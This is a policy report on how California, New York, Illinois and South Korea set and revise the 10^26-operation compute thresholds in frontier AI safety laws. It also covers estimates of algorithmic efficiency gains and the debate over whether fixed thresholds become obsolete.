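These aims support raising the compute threshold. To keep it at the same fraction of the largest training run as in 2025, the Department would have to recommend between 1.3 × 10^27 and 2 × 10^27 operations. Alder would then no longer be covered by the law. The second aim also supports changing the definition of a frontier developer, which currently includes anyone who "has trained" a frontier model. Under that definition, a company that trained one in 2025 and then fell far behind remains a frontier developer indefinitely.

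Section 22757.14 is poorly suited to a recommendation to lower the compute threshold because weaker models had become dangerous. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

The Department must take five things into account:

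- similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- whether developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them;
- how simple it is to work out who is covered;
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

The last three mostly favour keeping an operation count, although outsiders can't easily verify one while developers keep their compute secret. Revenue is a simple measure, but a company may not know in advance which class it will fall into. If Alder starts a run in November and releases the model in March, its accounts for the year the run started will decide which duties apply at release.

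The first factor is partly binding because the Department "shall align" with a definition in a federal law or regulation, to the extent that this is consistent with the Act's purposes. It currently has little to align with, since Order 14110 was revoked and Trump's 2026 order sets up only a voluntary review. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^27, the Department would probably have to recommend the same figure, but California's 10^26 would remain until the Legislature changed it or federal law overrode the Act.

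The Department's recommendations take effect only if the Legislature passes a new statute. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes this, though it still credits the review with making the definitions adaptable. *From Veto to Victory*, by the law firm BCLP, goes further and says that the review "ensures the regulation stays current". That overstates the review's effect, because the Legislature can ignore the report. The Act gives one agency, the Office of Emergency Services, power to make regulations, but only so that it can accept compliance with equivalent federal incident-reporting rules.

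A new statute also takes time. SB 53 took nearly nine months from introduction to signature. California statutes normally take effect on the following 1 January, unless two-thirds of each house vote to pass them as urgency statutes. A threshold that the Department recommends on 1 January 2027 would therefore normally not apply until 1 January 2028 at the earliest. To keep up with the largest training runs, the Department would have to recommend a threshold for the following year's models, which the section's wording seems to permit.

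### What happened in 2026

The California Department of Technology has so far collected opinions, asking on its website for comments on each of the three definitions and reserving the right to publish them with the commenters' names. It planned information sessions on how to submit comments, set up a mailing list, and promised to review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. In August 2026, the state's register of mandatory reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing. The Department had apparently not published a recommendation by December, though it still had until 1 January.

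No 2026 statute appears to have changed SB 53's definitions. An August copy of a National Law Review article still listed the thresholds as 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. In September, Newsom signed two more AI laws. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors. As CBS News describes them, neither law changes the compute or revenue test.

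On 18 November Newsom released recommendations from four outside experts he had asked to review the state's AI safety laws. The experts called for mandatory independent testing, state authority to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model, and possible limits on using AI to design its successors. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, included independent audits and a shutdown capability.

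The recommendations do not appear to include a new compute or revenue figure. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, the experts would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, but that amount would not determine who must report. The governor's release, printed in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), calls for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", which could cover more companies than today's frontier developers.

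If legislators adopt the recommendations, the definitions will matter more. Under the current law, a misplaced threshold means that a company like Alder has to produce a short report. The burden would be far greater if every frontier developer had to pay for independent testing and prove that it could shut its models down. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and the Department's first recommendations are due less than four weeks later. Any bill that follows will go to Newsom's successor, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra.

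## Later frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and South Korea

New York, Illinois and South Korea also use a threshold of 10^26 operations to determine which AI developers have safety duties. New York and Illinois wrote the figure into statutes that take effect on 1 January 2027, so changing it will require a vote of their legislatures. South Korea set it in a presidential decree, in force since 22 January 2026, which the president and cabinet can amend without parliament. Some other AI laws, such as Japan's AI promotion act of 2025 and Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, contain no compute threshold.

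### New York's first version

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December, on condition that lawmakers pass changes they had agreed on with her, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. In New York, such an agreed change is called a chapter amendment.

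The Act that Hochul signed defined a frontier model in two ways, according to Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*. The first definition covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). SB 1047 had used the same two tests. The second covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained using a large model, or the text it produces, to have similar abilities. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, a distilled model counted if its compute cost more than $5 million.

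At 2024 prices, $5 million bought about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the general threshold. The distillation test could therefore cover models trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations, while SB 53 cannot cover such models.

However, the duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A startup that distilled another company's model for $6 million would have had no duties. The distillation test mattered mainly for large developers, because it covered the cheaper models they derived from their biggest ones.

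As computing prices fell, the $100 million test for a single model would have excluded more and more models above 10^26 operations, as in SB 1047.

### The amended New York definition

The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeals the original article and replaces it with one largely modelled on SB 53. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 6 January 2026, the second chamber passed it on 11 March and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to Pozza, Scott and White.

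| | As signed in December 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs | More than 10^26 operations |
| Distilled models | More than $5 million in compute costs | No separate test |
| Who has the full duties | Companies that spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million in the preceding calendar year |
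| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Date of effect | 90th day after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

New York kept the 10^26 figure, but its lawmakers are apparently the only ones so far to have rewritten the tests around a compute threshold after it became law, and they did so before anyone had experience of applying the Act. By a literal count, the original definition was in force for about a week, from 19 March, the ninetieth day after Hochul's first signature, until she signed the new date on 27 March. There is no sign that anyone enforced it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), the codified version, now carries the 2027 date.

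Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the class of large developers. The amendment does narrow it for Alder, the invented company with $200 million in revenue and a model that cost $250 million to train. Alder had the full duties under the first version and now has only the short list. But the amendment also extends the full duties to some companies that the first version would not have covered, such as one with $10 billion in revenue that trains its only large model with just over 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $63 million in 2026. As training gets cheaper, the amendment will add more companies like this one.

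Like SB 53, the amended Act adds computation from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts the state's accredited universities when they do academic research. A large frontier developer must also file a statement naming its owners and contacts, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.

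### What New York's new office can change

An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will administer the RAISE Act. Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and to consider extra reporting or publication requirements. The section does not mention the act's definitions.

The office almost certainly cannot replace 10^26 with 10^27, because a rule that implements a statute cannot contradict it. New York courts have enforced limits on agency rulemaking. In 1987 the state's highest court struck down a public health council's smoking restrictions. The council had a very broad mandate, but the court held that such policy choices belonged to the legislature.

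The office has more discretion over counting and reporting. It could probably explain how developers should count operations, since the Act doesn't. It could also require extra information from only some developers, such as those with a model above 10^27 operations. That would create a second threshold by regulation, but only for the additional duties. A developer with a model at 2 × 10^26 would still have every duty in the statute, and the office could not impose duties on a developer whose largest model is at 5 × 10^25.

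New York's office can only recommend changes to the main compute figure. From 1 January 2028 it must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes "recommended updates to this article, if any". California's Department of Technology has to review each definition against a list of factors, but New York's office has no such list and could report for years without mentioning the compute figure. It will, however, receive incident reports and risk summaries from developers, so it should know more than the Californian department about whether the threshold covers the right models.

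### Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as modelled on the California and New York laws. Unlike those laws, the Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

The Illinois Act covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later modifications. The heavier duties apply to developers whose revenue, with affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* confirms both figures for the Act as signed. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the compute figure to Biden's Executive Order 14110,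 which had been revoked almost a year and a half earlier.

In the version the Senate passed before the bill went to the House, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not let the Illinois Emergency Management Agency, which administers the law with the Attorney General, change its definitions, including the compute threshold. By 1 January 2029 and every year after that, the agency must send lawmakers a report with any updates it recommends. The Senate's version also gives the state exclusive power to regulate frontier AI, so Chicago and other cities cannot set their own thresholds.

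"Artificial intelligence" is the only term the bill defines by reference to another law, the state's Digital Voice and Likeness Protection Act. An amendment to that act could therefore change the bill's definition, but this would hardly affect a model trained with 10^26 operations, which would count as AI under any likely wording. The bill's compute and revenue figures are not tied to California's or New York's.

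The Senate's text connects the Act to federal law in a different way. The agency must list on its website any federal law, regulation or guidance that is at least as strict as the Act on incident reporting and also requires equivalent independent audits. A developer that chooses to follow the listed federal rules counts as complying with the Illinois Act to the extent that it meets them. Order 14110 would not have qualified, because it required no audits.

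This mechanism changes how a developer complies but not who is covered. Suppose Congress regulated only models above 10^27 operations. A company with a model at 5 × 10^26 would still be a frontier developer in Illinois, so it would have to follow either the Illinois rules or the federal standards. Voluntarily meeting the federal standards would satisfy Illinois and may be cheaper than following two sets of rules. New York's option is narrower because its office may accept federal rules only in place of the state's incident reports.

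### South Korea's decree

South Korea's National Assembly left the training-compute threshold in the AI Basic Act to be set by presidential decree. Article 32 requires companies to manage the risks of AI systems that reach the threshold. The Act leaves other details to decrees as well. For example, its list of "high-impact" uses, such as student assessment, ends with any further areas "prescribed by Presidential Decree", according to the English translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*.

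South Korea's president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before the Act took effect, and Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026) records it as Presidential Decree No. 36053. The Ministry of Science and ICT, which drafted the decree, chose a threshold of 10^26 after looking at rules abroad, including the American figure. Biden's officials had used 10^26 as a placeholder, and it became part of Korean law a year after Trump revoked the executive order that contained it.

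The Korean test has more parts than the American ones. The International Trade Administration, a US Commerce Department agency that advises exporters, lists three criteria:

- training compute above 10^26 FLOP;
- use of state-of-the-art technology;
- a potentially broad impact on fundamental rights.

A system apparently has to meet all of the criteria. According to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the draft decree also required systems to meet further criteria besides the compute threshold, and left those criteria to a public notice. The draft covered systems trained with 10^26 operations or more, while American statutes cover only those above 10^26, but this difference has no practical effect.

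Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* wrongly describes 10^26 as operations per second. At that speed, Grok-3's estimated training would have taken about five seconds.

The second criterion makes the Korean threshold less likely to become too broad over time. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations may be far from the state of the art in 2028, and it would then fall outside the safety duties without an amendment. Its developer would still be covered under New York's law. However, the criterion can't extend the duties to a highly capable model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, because that model fails the compute test.

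The extra conditions also make the law harder to predict, because a company can estimate its training compute in advance but can't be sure what officials will regard as state of the art. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, the ministry drafted a separate Safety Assurance Notice to explain which systems are covered and what their operators must do, including submitting results. Through that notice, the ministry has considerable influence over which systems the law covers, even if the 10^26 threshold stays the same. CCIA (2025), a US technology trade group, complained of further uncertainty because the draft did not separate the responsibilities of companies that develop AI from those of companies that only build it into a service.

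When the ministry published its first draft in September 2025, no Korean or foreign model met the compute standard, according to The Asia Business Daily, though the government expected one to do so soon. This seems inconsistent with Epoch's estimate of 4.6 × 10^26 for Grok-3, which xAI had released seven months earlier. The ministry may have relied on figures that developers had confirmed, or counted only systems that also met the other conditions.

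### Amending a decree and amending a statute in Korea

To change the 10^26 threshold, the ministry drafts an amendment to the decree and publishes it for comment, normally for 40 days. Government lawyers review the text, the cabinet discusses it and the president signs it. The National Assembly does not vote on the change. If the threshold were in the Act, the Assembly would have to pass an amendment, and the president could veto it.

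The original decree went from formal notice to signature in ten weeks. The ministry took public comments from 12 November to 22 December 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment Until December*. Two days after the comment period closed, the ministry announced that it would keep the decree largely as drafted. Yoo (2025) reports in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the comments concerned the safety duties, among other subjects, and that the ministry rejected calls to suspend the law's obligations but promised to hold off on fines for a time.

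The government has since amended the decree once. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) reports that the ministry gave notice on 21 May 2026 of changes that would take effect on 21 July. The changes implement an amendment to the Act that the Assembly passed on 30 December 2025. They cover public procurement, support for people with poor access to AI, startup funding and research institutes. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) reports that the government approved them on 14 July. Korea can therefore amend the decree within about two months of giving notice, though no report mentions a change to the compute criterion.

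Article 32 makes training compute the measure, so the cabinet can raise or lower the required amount, but only the Assembly could replace compute with another measure, such as a capability test.

### When one law changes its number

The three American statutes now have the same compute and revenue thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that Illinois closely follows the other two. However, officials in each state are to review their law separately and at different times.

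| | California | New York | Illinois (Senate text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises lawmakers | Department of Technology | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency, with the Attorney General |
| First advice due | 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |
| Must the advice cover the definitions? | Yes | No | No |

None of the three agencies has to consult the others. California's department has to consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, but the Act does not list those in other states' laws.

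Suppose California raises its threshold to 10^27 operations in 2028 and New York and Illinois leave theirs unchanged. A hypothetical company, Cedar, has trained a model with 5 × 10^26 operations and earned $2 billion last year. Cedar would have no duties in California but full duties in New York and Illinois, which a company selling a model nationwide would find hard to avoid. It would therefore still need a safety framework, incident reports and an audit. The main effect of California's change would be that the state no longer received its own information about Cedar.

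Lowering the threshold would have the opposite effect. If Illinois cut its threshold to 10^25, Birch, which has a model at 5 × 10^25 and $50 billion in revenue, would have to write a framework and hire an auditor wherever it was based. One state can therefore tighten the rules for most developers that operate nationwide, but loosening them requires the other states to act too, so a state that wants a higher threshold has little reason to go first.

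South Korea could adopt a threshold change made abroad more quickly than the American states could adopt one another's. Its ministry chose 10^26 partly because the figure was common abroad, and the same reasoning would support a new number if California or the EU adopted one. Cedar would still need relief from every government whose market it serves.

Congress could end the differences among state laws by replacing them with a single federal law. Pozza and colleagues note that New York's separate standard is in tension with the Trump administration's efforts to promote comprehensive federal legislation. A federal law could set a new compute threshold or none, but South Korea's decree would keep its 10^26 threshold until the cabinet changed it.

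## Whether gains in algorithmic efficiency make a fixed number obsolete

All of these laws set a fixed number of operations, but the number needed to reach a given capability keeps falling. Developers find better network designs, clean up their training text, and divide their compute better between model size and the amount of training text. Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which such methods cut the training compute a given capability requires. If it rises threefold in a year, a capability that took 3 × 10^25 operations to reach last year takes 10^25 now.

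As algorithms become more efficient, a new model can match the performance of one trained above a legal threshold while using less compute than the threshold. How soon this happens depends on how fast efficiency improves, and published estimates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Three estimates of the rate

The estimate that later work usually starts from covers 2012 to 2023. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and about 230 of the models came with enough detail to use. The team fitted a scaling law to them:

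loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants set by the fit. The researchers let N and D grow with the publication date, so a model from 2020 is counted as having more parameters and more training text than an identical one from 2019. Because training compute is about 6 × N × D, the two gains multiply. They tried about 90 versions of the formula and preferred those that best predicted models left out of the fit.

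"Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, an efficiency gain of just under threefold a year. The 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months corresponds to gains of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main run in which a model learns to predict text, and excludes all later improvements, such as better fine-tuning.

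How well a model predicts Wikipedia says little about how well it writes code, and most tests of such skills become too easy within a year or two. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, therefore combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. GPT-4 stands at 1.60 on it and GPT-5 at 2.65. They then assumed that

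capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where k measures how much capability extra compute buys and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same methods and data within each family and varied the size. The average was 0.168. With k fixed at that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six times as much, so efficiency improved about sixfold a year.

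That result rests on just 12 Llama models. The first two families imply gains of fivefold and fourfold a year, and Llama 3.1 implies 20-fold because its k, which measures how much capability rises with compute, is lower. When more compute adds little capability, the formula attributes more of the observed progress to better methods. The researchers distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it, and their overall range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

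The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to keep the option of halting frontier AI development. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) uses Epoch's estimates of training compute and scores from the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis calculates by averaging ten tests. It does not use a scaling law. For each level of the index, Scher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold a year in an average weighted by Scher's own judgement, rounded to 60 in the title.

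The individual trend lines differ widely. The compute needed to score 50 fell about twofold a year, while the compute needed to score 45 fell about 30,000-fold a year, a rate projected from seven months of data. One critic, commenting on the post, called this spread a sign of an unreliable method and suspected that two models with unusually high compute, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-3, had driven the result. When Scher removed both, the average dropped to 44 and the median stayed at 16, so the median is the better figure to use. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress and predicted a fall of about 13-fold over the following year. Scher expected 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

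| | Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Ho, Denain and colleagues | Scher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardstick | Loss on standard texts | 38 tests on one scale | Index of ten tests |
| Counts gains from later training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gain per year | Just under 3-fold | About 6-fold | 16-fold to 60-fold |
| Stated uncertainty | 1.8 to 5.3 | 1 to 50 | 2 to 200 (forecast) |

Other figures cluster near the low end. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, cites a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about threefold derived from the falling prices of open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The agreement among these figures is weaker evidence than it appears, because prices, test scores and loss on Wikipedia text measure different things.

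### Catching up is faster than leading

The estimates differ largely because they measure different things. Scher measures catch-up, or how quickly the minimum compute needed to reach a capability falls once some developer has reached it. The two studies led by Ho are closer to measuring progress at the frontier, meaning how much new methods alone improve the best models for a given amount of compute.

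Catch-up is faster for several reasons. The first developer to reach a capability often uses more compute than necessary, and Grok-3 is the usual example. Later developers know it can be done and may know roughly how the leader did it. They can also train on text generated by the leader's model. Catch-up figures also include gains from later stages of training, which the 2012–2023 study leaves out.

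Test scores probably overstate how far models trained with less compute have caught up. Test questions are more likely to have appeared in newer models' training data, and developers tune these models to do well on popular tests. Many also reason at length before answering, which shifts some of the compute from training to use. Such a model can score well with little training compute and still be expensive to run on hard problems.

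Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run, and most of the gain apparently shows up only in larger runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that, for models trained with about 10^15 operations, all the innovations it tested, combined, cut the compute needed only 7.9-fold compared with LSTMs, an older type of network. A halving every eight months from 2012 to 2023 would have cut it about 90,000-fold. The paper also finds that 72% of the gain at 2023 compute levels, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from replacing LSTMs with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training text.

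A rate of algorithmic progress measured mainly on small models may be too low for training runs of 10^25 or 10^26 operations. Ho, Denain and colleagues raise this possibility but lack the data to test it. If progress comes in jumps, a threshold can remain useful for several years and then quickly become obsolete.

### How long a capability stays above a threshold

Suppose a developer first reaches some capability with C operations, and efficiency then improves g-fold every year. After one year the same capability takes C/g operations, after two years C/g², and after t years C/g^t. It falls to the threshold T when

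C / g^t = T

Rearranging gives g^t = C/T, and taking logarithms of both sides gives the escape time:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations is close to Epoch's estimate for Grok-3. With a threshold of 10^26, C/T is 5, so at threefold annual progress t is 1.61/1.10, or about 1.5 years. The table also includes a run of 7 × 10^27 operations, roughly the size expected of the largest run in December 2026 if recent growth has continued.

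| Efficiency gain per year | From 5 × 10^26 to below 10^26 | From 5 × 10^26 to below 10^25 | From 7 × 10^27 to below 10^26 | From 7 × 10^27 to below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.5 years | 3.6 years | 3.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 6-fold | 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 16-fold | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 60-fold | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

The escape time depends on the logarithm of g, so the dispute over g matters less than it seems. Raising g from 3 to 60, a factor of 20, shortens the escape time by less than a factor of four. Even at the slowest rate, the compute needed for a capability first reached at 5 × 10^26 falls below the American threshold within a year and a half.

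By the same formula, raising the EU threshold tenfold to 10^26, as has been proposed, would shorten every escape time by ln(10)/ln(g). That is 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples each year and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold. For that long, new models with a given capability would fall below the new threshold but above the old one, so the EU would no longer cover them automatically.

As the largest training runs grow, the compute needed for a new capability starts further above a fixed threshold and takes longer to fall below it. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the compute needed for a capability first reached with 5 × 10^26 operations falls below a threshold of 10^26 in under a year. For a capability first reached with 7 × 10^27 operations, this takes almost two and a half years.

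### Where the formula can fail

Grok-3, released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations and scored at least 45 but less than 50 on the version of the Intelligence Index that Scher used. In late September, seven and a half months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 operations. That is less than a hundredth of Grok-3's compute and below both the American and the European thresholds. At sixfold annual progress, the formula predicts that matching Grok-3 with compute below the European threshold would take more than two years.

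The formula's error comes mainly from C, the compute used by the first developer to reach a capability. The formula assumes this was about as little as the methods of the day allowed, but xAI apparently used more for Grok-3. OpenAI's o1 plausibly reached a similar score earlier with less compute, though OpenAI has not disclosed the figure. When C is too high, the formula overstates how long a capability will stay above a threshold. Using a catch-up rate for g, the rate of efficiency gains, corrects for some of this.

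Another assumption is that g stays constant over time and at every scale. If many gains appear only in large runs, the compute needed for a given capability should fall more slowly as runs get smaller, and it may never get as low as a straight extrapolation suggests.

The formula also treats capability as one number. The scale built by Ho, Denain and colleagues predicts most test scores well but underrates Anthropic's Claude models on a coding test and overrates several of them on a test with images. A model trained with less compute can therefore match one trained with more on ten popular tests and still be considerably worse or better at the skill that worries a regulator, such as finding software flaws.

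Finally, the law itself could change g. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a compute threshold gives developers one more reason to train with less. The effect is probably small, because a run of 10^26 operations costs tens of millions of dollars or more, which already gives developers a strong reason to economise. The legal incentive should matter mostly to a company that expects to finish slightly above a threshold.

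### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek had already shown in December 2024 how much capability fits below the thresholds. Its model DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any given token, and DeepSeek (2024) reports that it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter method gives

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

That is a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one.

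The chip hours support this figure. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours of Nvidia H800 time for pre-training, so each chip must have averaged about 340 teraFLOP/s, not far from the 400 that Meta got from its H100s. Extending the model to longer texts and fine-tuning it took another 124,000 hours, which at the same speed brings the total to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate would have to be too low by a factor of nearly three for the model to exceed 10^25.

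Only some of the techniques that made DeepSeek-V3 cheap to train reduced its operation count. The company did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster than the usual 16-bit ones, and it overlapped calculation with communication so that chips waited less. Neither change lowers the operation count, because a multiplication counts as one operation regardless of the numbers' length. The model also leaves most of its network idle for each token, which does lower the count. The widely quoted price of $5.576 million, which assumes $2 per chip hour and excludes earlier research and experiments, reflects both kinds of saving, so it is a poor guide to how far a model is from a threshold.

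Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, took 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, 11 to 12 times as many as V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was nevertheless the strongest openly available model and performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on standard benchmarks. It trailed both in factual knowledge in English and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering. An 11-fold reduction in five months would be more than 300-fold a year. No study proposes such a rate for the field as a whole, which suggests that Meta's older, simpler design used more computation than necessary to reach that level.

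DeepSeek-V3 was close behind the frontier. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1.97, and o1, which OpenAI released in full the same month as V3, scores 2.28. Leading models have gained about 0.55 a year, so a model level with GPT-4o was about eleven months behind o1, and a model level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about seven months behind.

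The laws of California, New York and Illinois impose no duties for a model like this unless its developer has also trained a larger one, and even then only a few general duties would apply to it. In the EU, it exceeds the Commission's 10^23 criterion for a general-purpose model, so the basic duties would apply if DeepSeek offers it there. The stricter duties would apply only if the Commission designated it.

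### Hooker's objection

Cases like this support an argument Sara Hooker made several months before DeepSeek-V3 appeared. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", so any hard-coded number is likely to fail. Hooker led the research lab of Cohere, an AI developer. Cohere drew on her essay in a policy primer, *The Limits of Thresholds*, in which it asks lawmakers to consider thresholds that move.

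Part of the argument is that developers can reach the same performance with less compute. Removing duplicates and weak examples from the training data reduces the amount of text they need, and better methods improve performance per operation. Hooker plots scores from a public leaderboard for open models and finds that the best model with fewer than 13 billion parameters outperforms a growing number of larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B, from Hooker's own lab, outperforms BLOOM 176B.

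These comparisons are weaker evidence for the claim than they appear. In both pairs the small model is newer, so they mostly show that efficiency improved over time, not that small models beat large ones built with the same methods. Parameter count is also a poor measure of training compute. Falcon 180B has 22 times the parameters of Llama-3 8B, but it trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens while Llama-3 8B trained on roughly 15 trillion. Multiplying parameters by tokens, Falcon used only about five times as much compute.

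Hooker also argues that researchers have a poor record of forecasting which abilities appear at which scale, so nobody can say whether danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more of their training data, but both problems occur in models far below either threshold. In mid-2024 no model in use met the American threshold, so lawmakers had prioritized hypothetical future risks over existing ones. Hooker's argument is a strong objection to treating 10^26 as the point where models become dangerous. It matters less to a lawmaker who set the number just above existing models to get a warning when somebody built something new.

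### The first-filter reply

In their reply to Hooker, Heim and Koessler accept that better methods weaken the link between compute and risk, but they think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for and misdescribes the laws that use them. They argue that a crude measure is good enough as a first filter for deciding which models to test, if the duties attached to it are light. They point to similar filters elsewhere in EU law. The Digital Services Act, for instance, uses a threshold of 45 million monthly users to decide which online platforms must assess their systemic risks.

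Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* also argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, because these have consistently been the leading language models.

Efficiency gains do little to weaken a threshold used this way, because the leading developers adopt better methods too and use the saved compute to train more capable models. If the largest run took 7 × 10^27 operations, a developer building a leading model in December 2026 with less than 10^26 would need methods about 70 times as efficient as those used in that run. DeepSeek's efficiency advantage over Llama 3.1 405B was about 11-fold. When EU negotiators agreed on 10^25 in December 2023, the largest known run was only five times the threshold, so a fivefold advantage would have been enough. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold becomes less likely to miss a leading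 model, although it also covers too many models.

The filter argument has a gap, however. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time on notices and tests, and the tests correct the mistake, but nobody runs those tests on a dangerous model that the threshold misses. More efficient algorithms increase only the second kind of mistake, so the argument depends on some other way of finding dangerous models below the threshold. The EU can designate such models. The three American states have no equivalent power, and apparently neither does South Korea.

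Heim and Koessler also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. That was reasonable in 2024, but later estimates of catch-up make it doubtful. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 5 × 10^26 operations to below the American threshold in seven months, less time than California needed to pass SB 53.

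### When the number stands for a fixed capability

A threshold can also be meant to cover every model that reaches a certain level of capability, and Hooker's objection holds for that purpose. To keep covering models as capable as those that took 10^25 operations to train in December 2023, the EU threshold would have had to fall to about 4 × 10^23 by December 2026 if efficiency improved threefold a year, or to 5 × 10^22 if it improved sixfold. The second figure is below the amount that the Commission uses to decide whether a model is general-purpose. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because efficiency gains are smaller in smaller training runs, but a threshold near them would still cover many ordinary models.

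Heim and Koessler list efficiency gains among the reasons to lower a threshold rather than keep it fixed. Erben and colleagues, including Heim, think it is increasingly difficult to track a fixed capability with compute. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* treats compute, capability and risk thresholds as tools with distinct functions that cannot replace one another. The two sides of the dispute disagree less on this point than their tone suggests.

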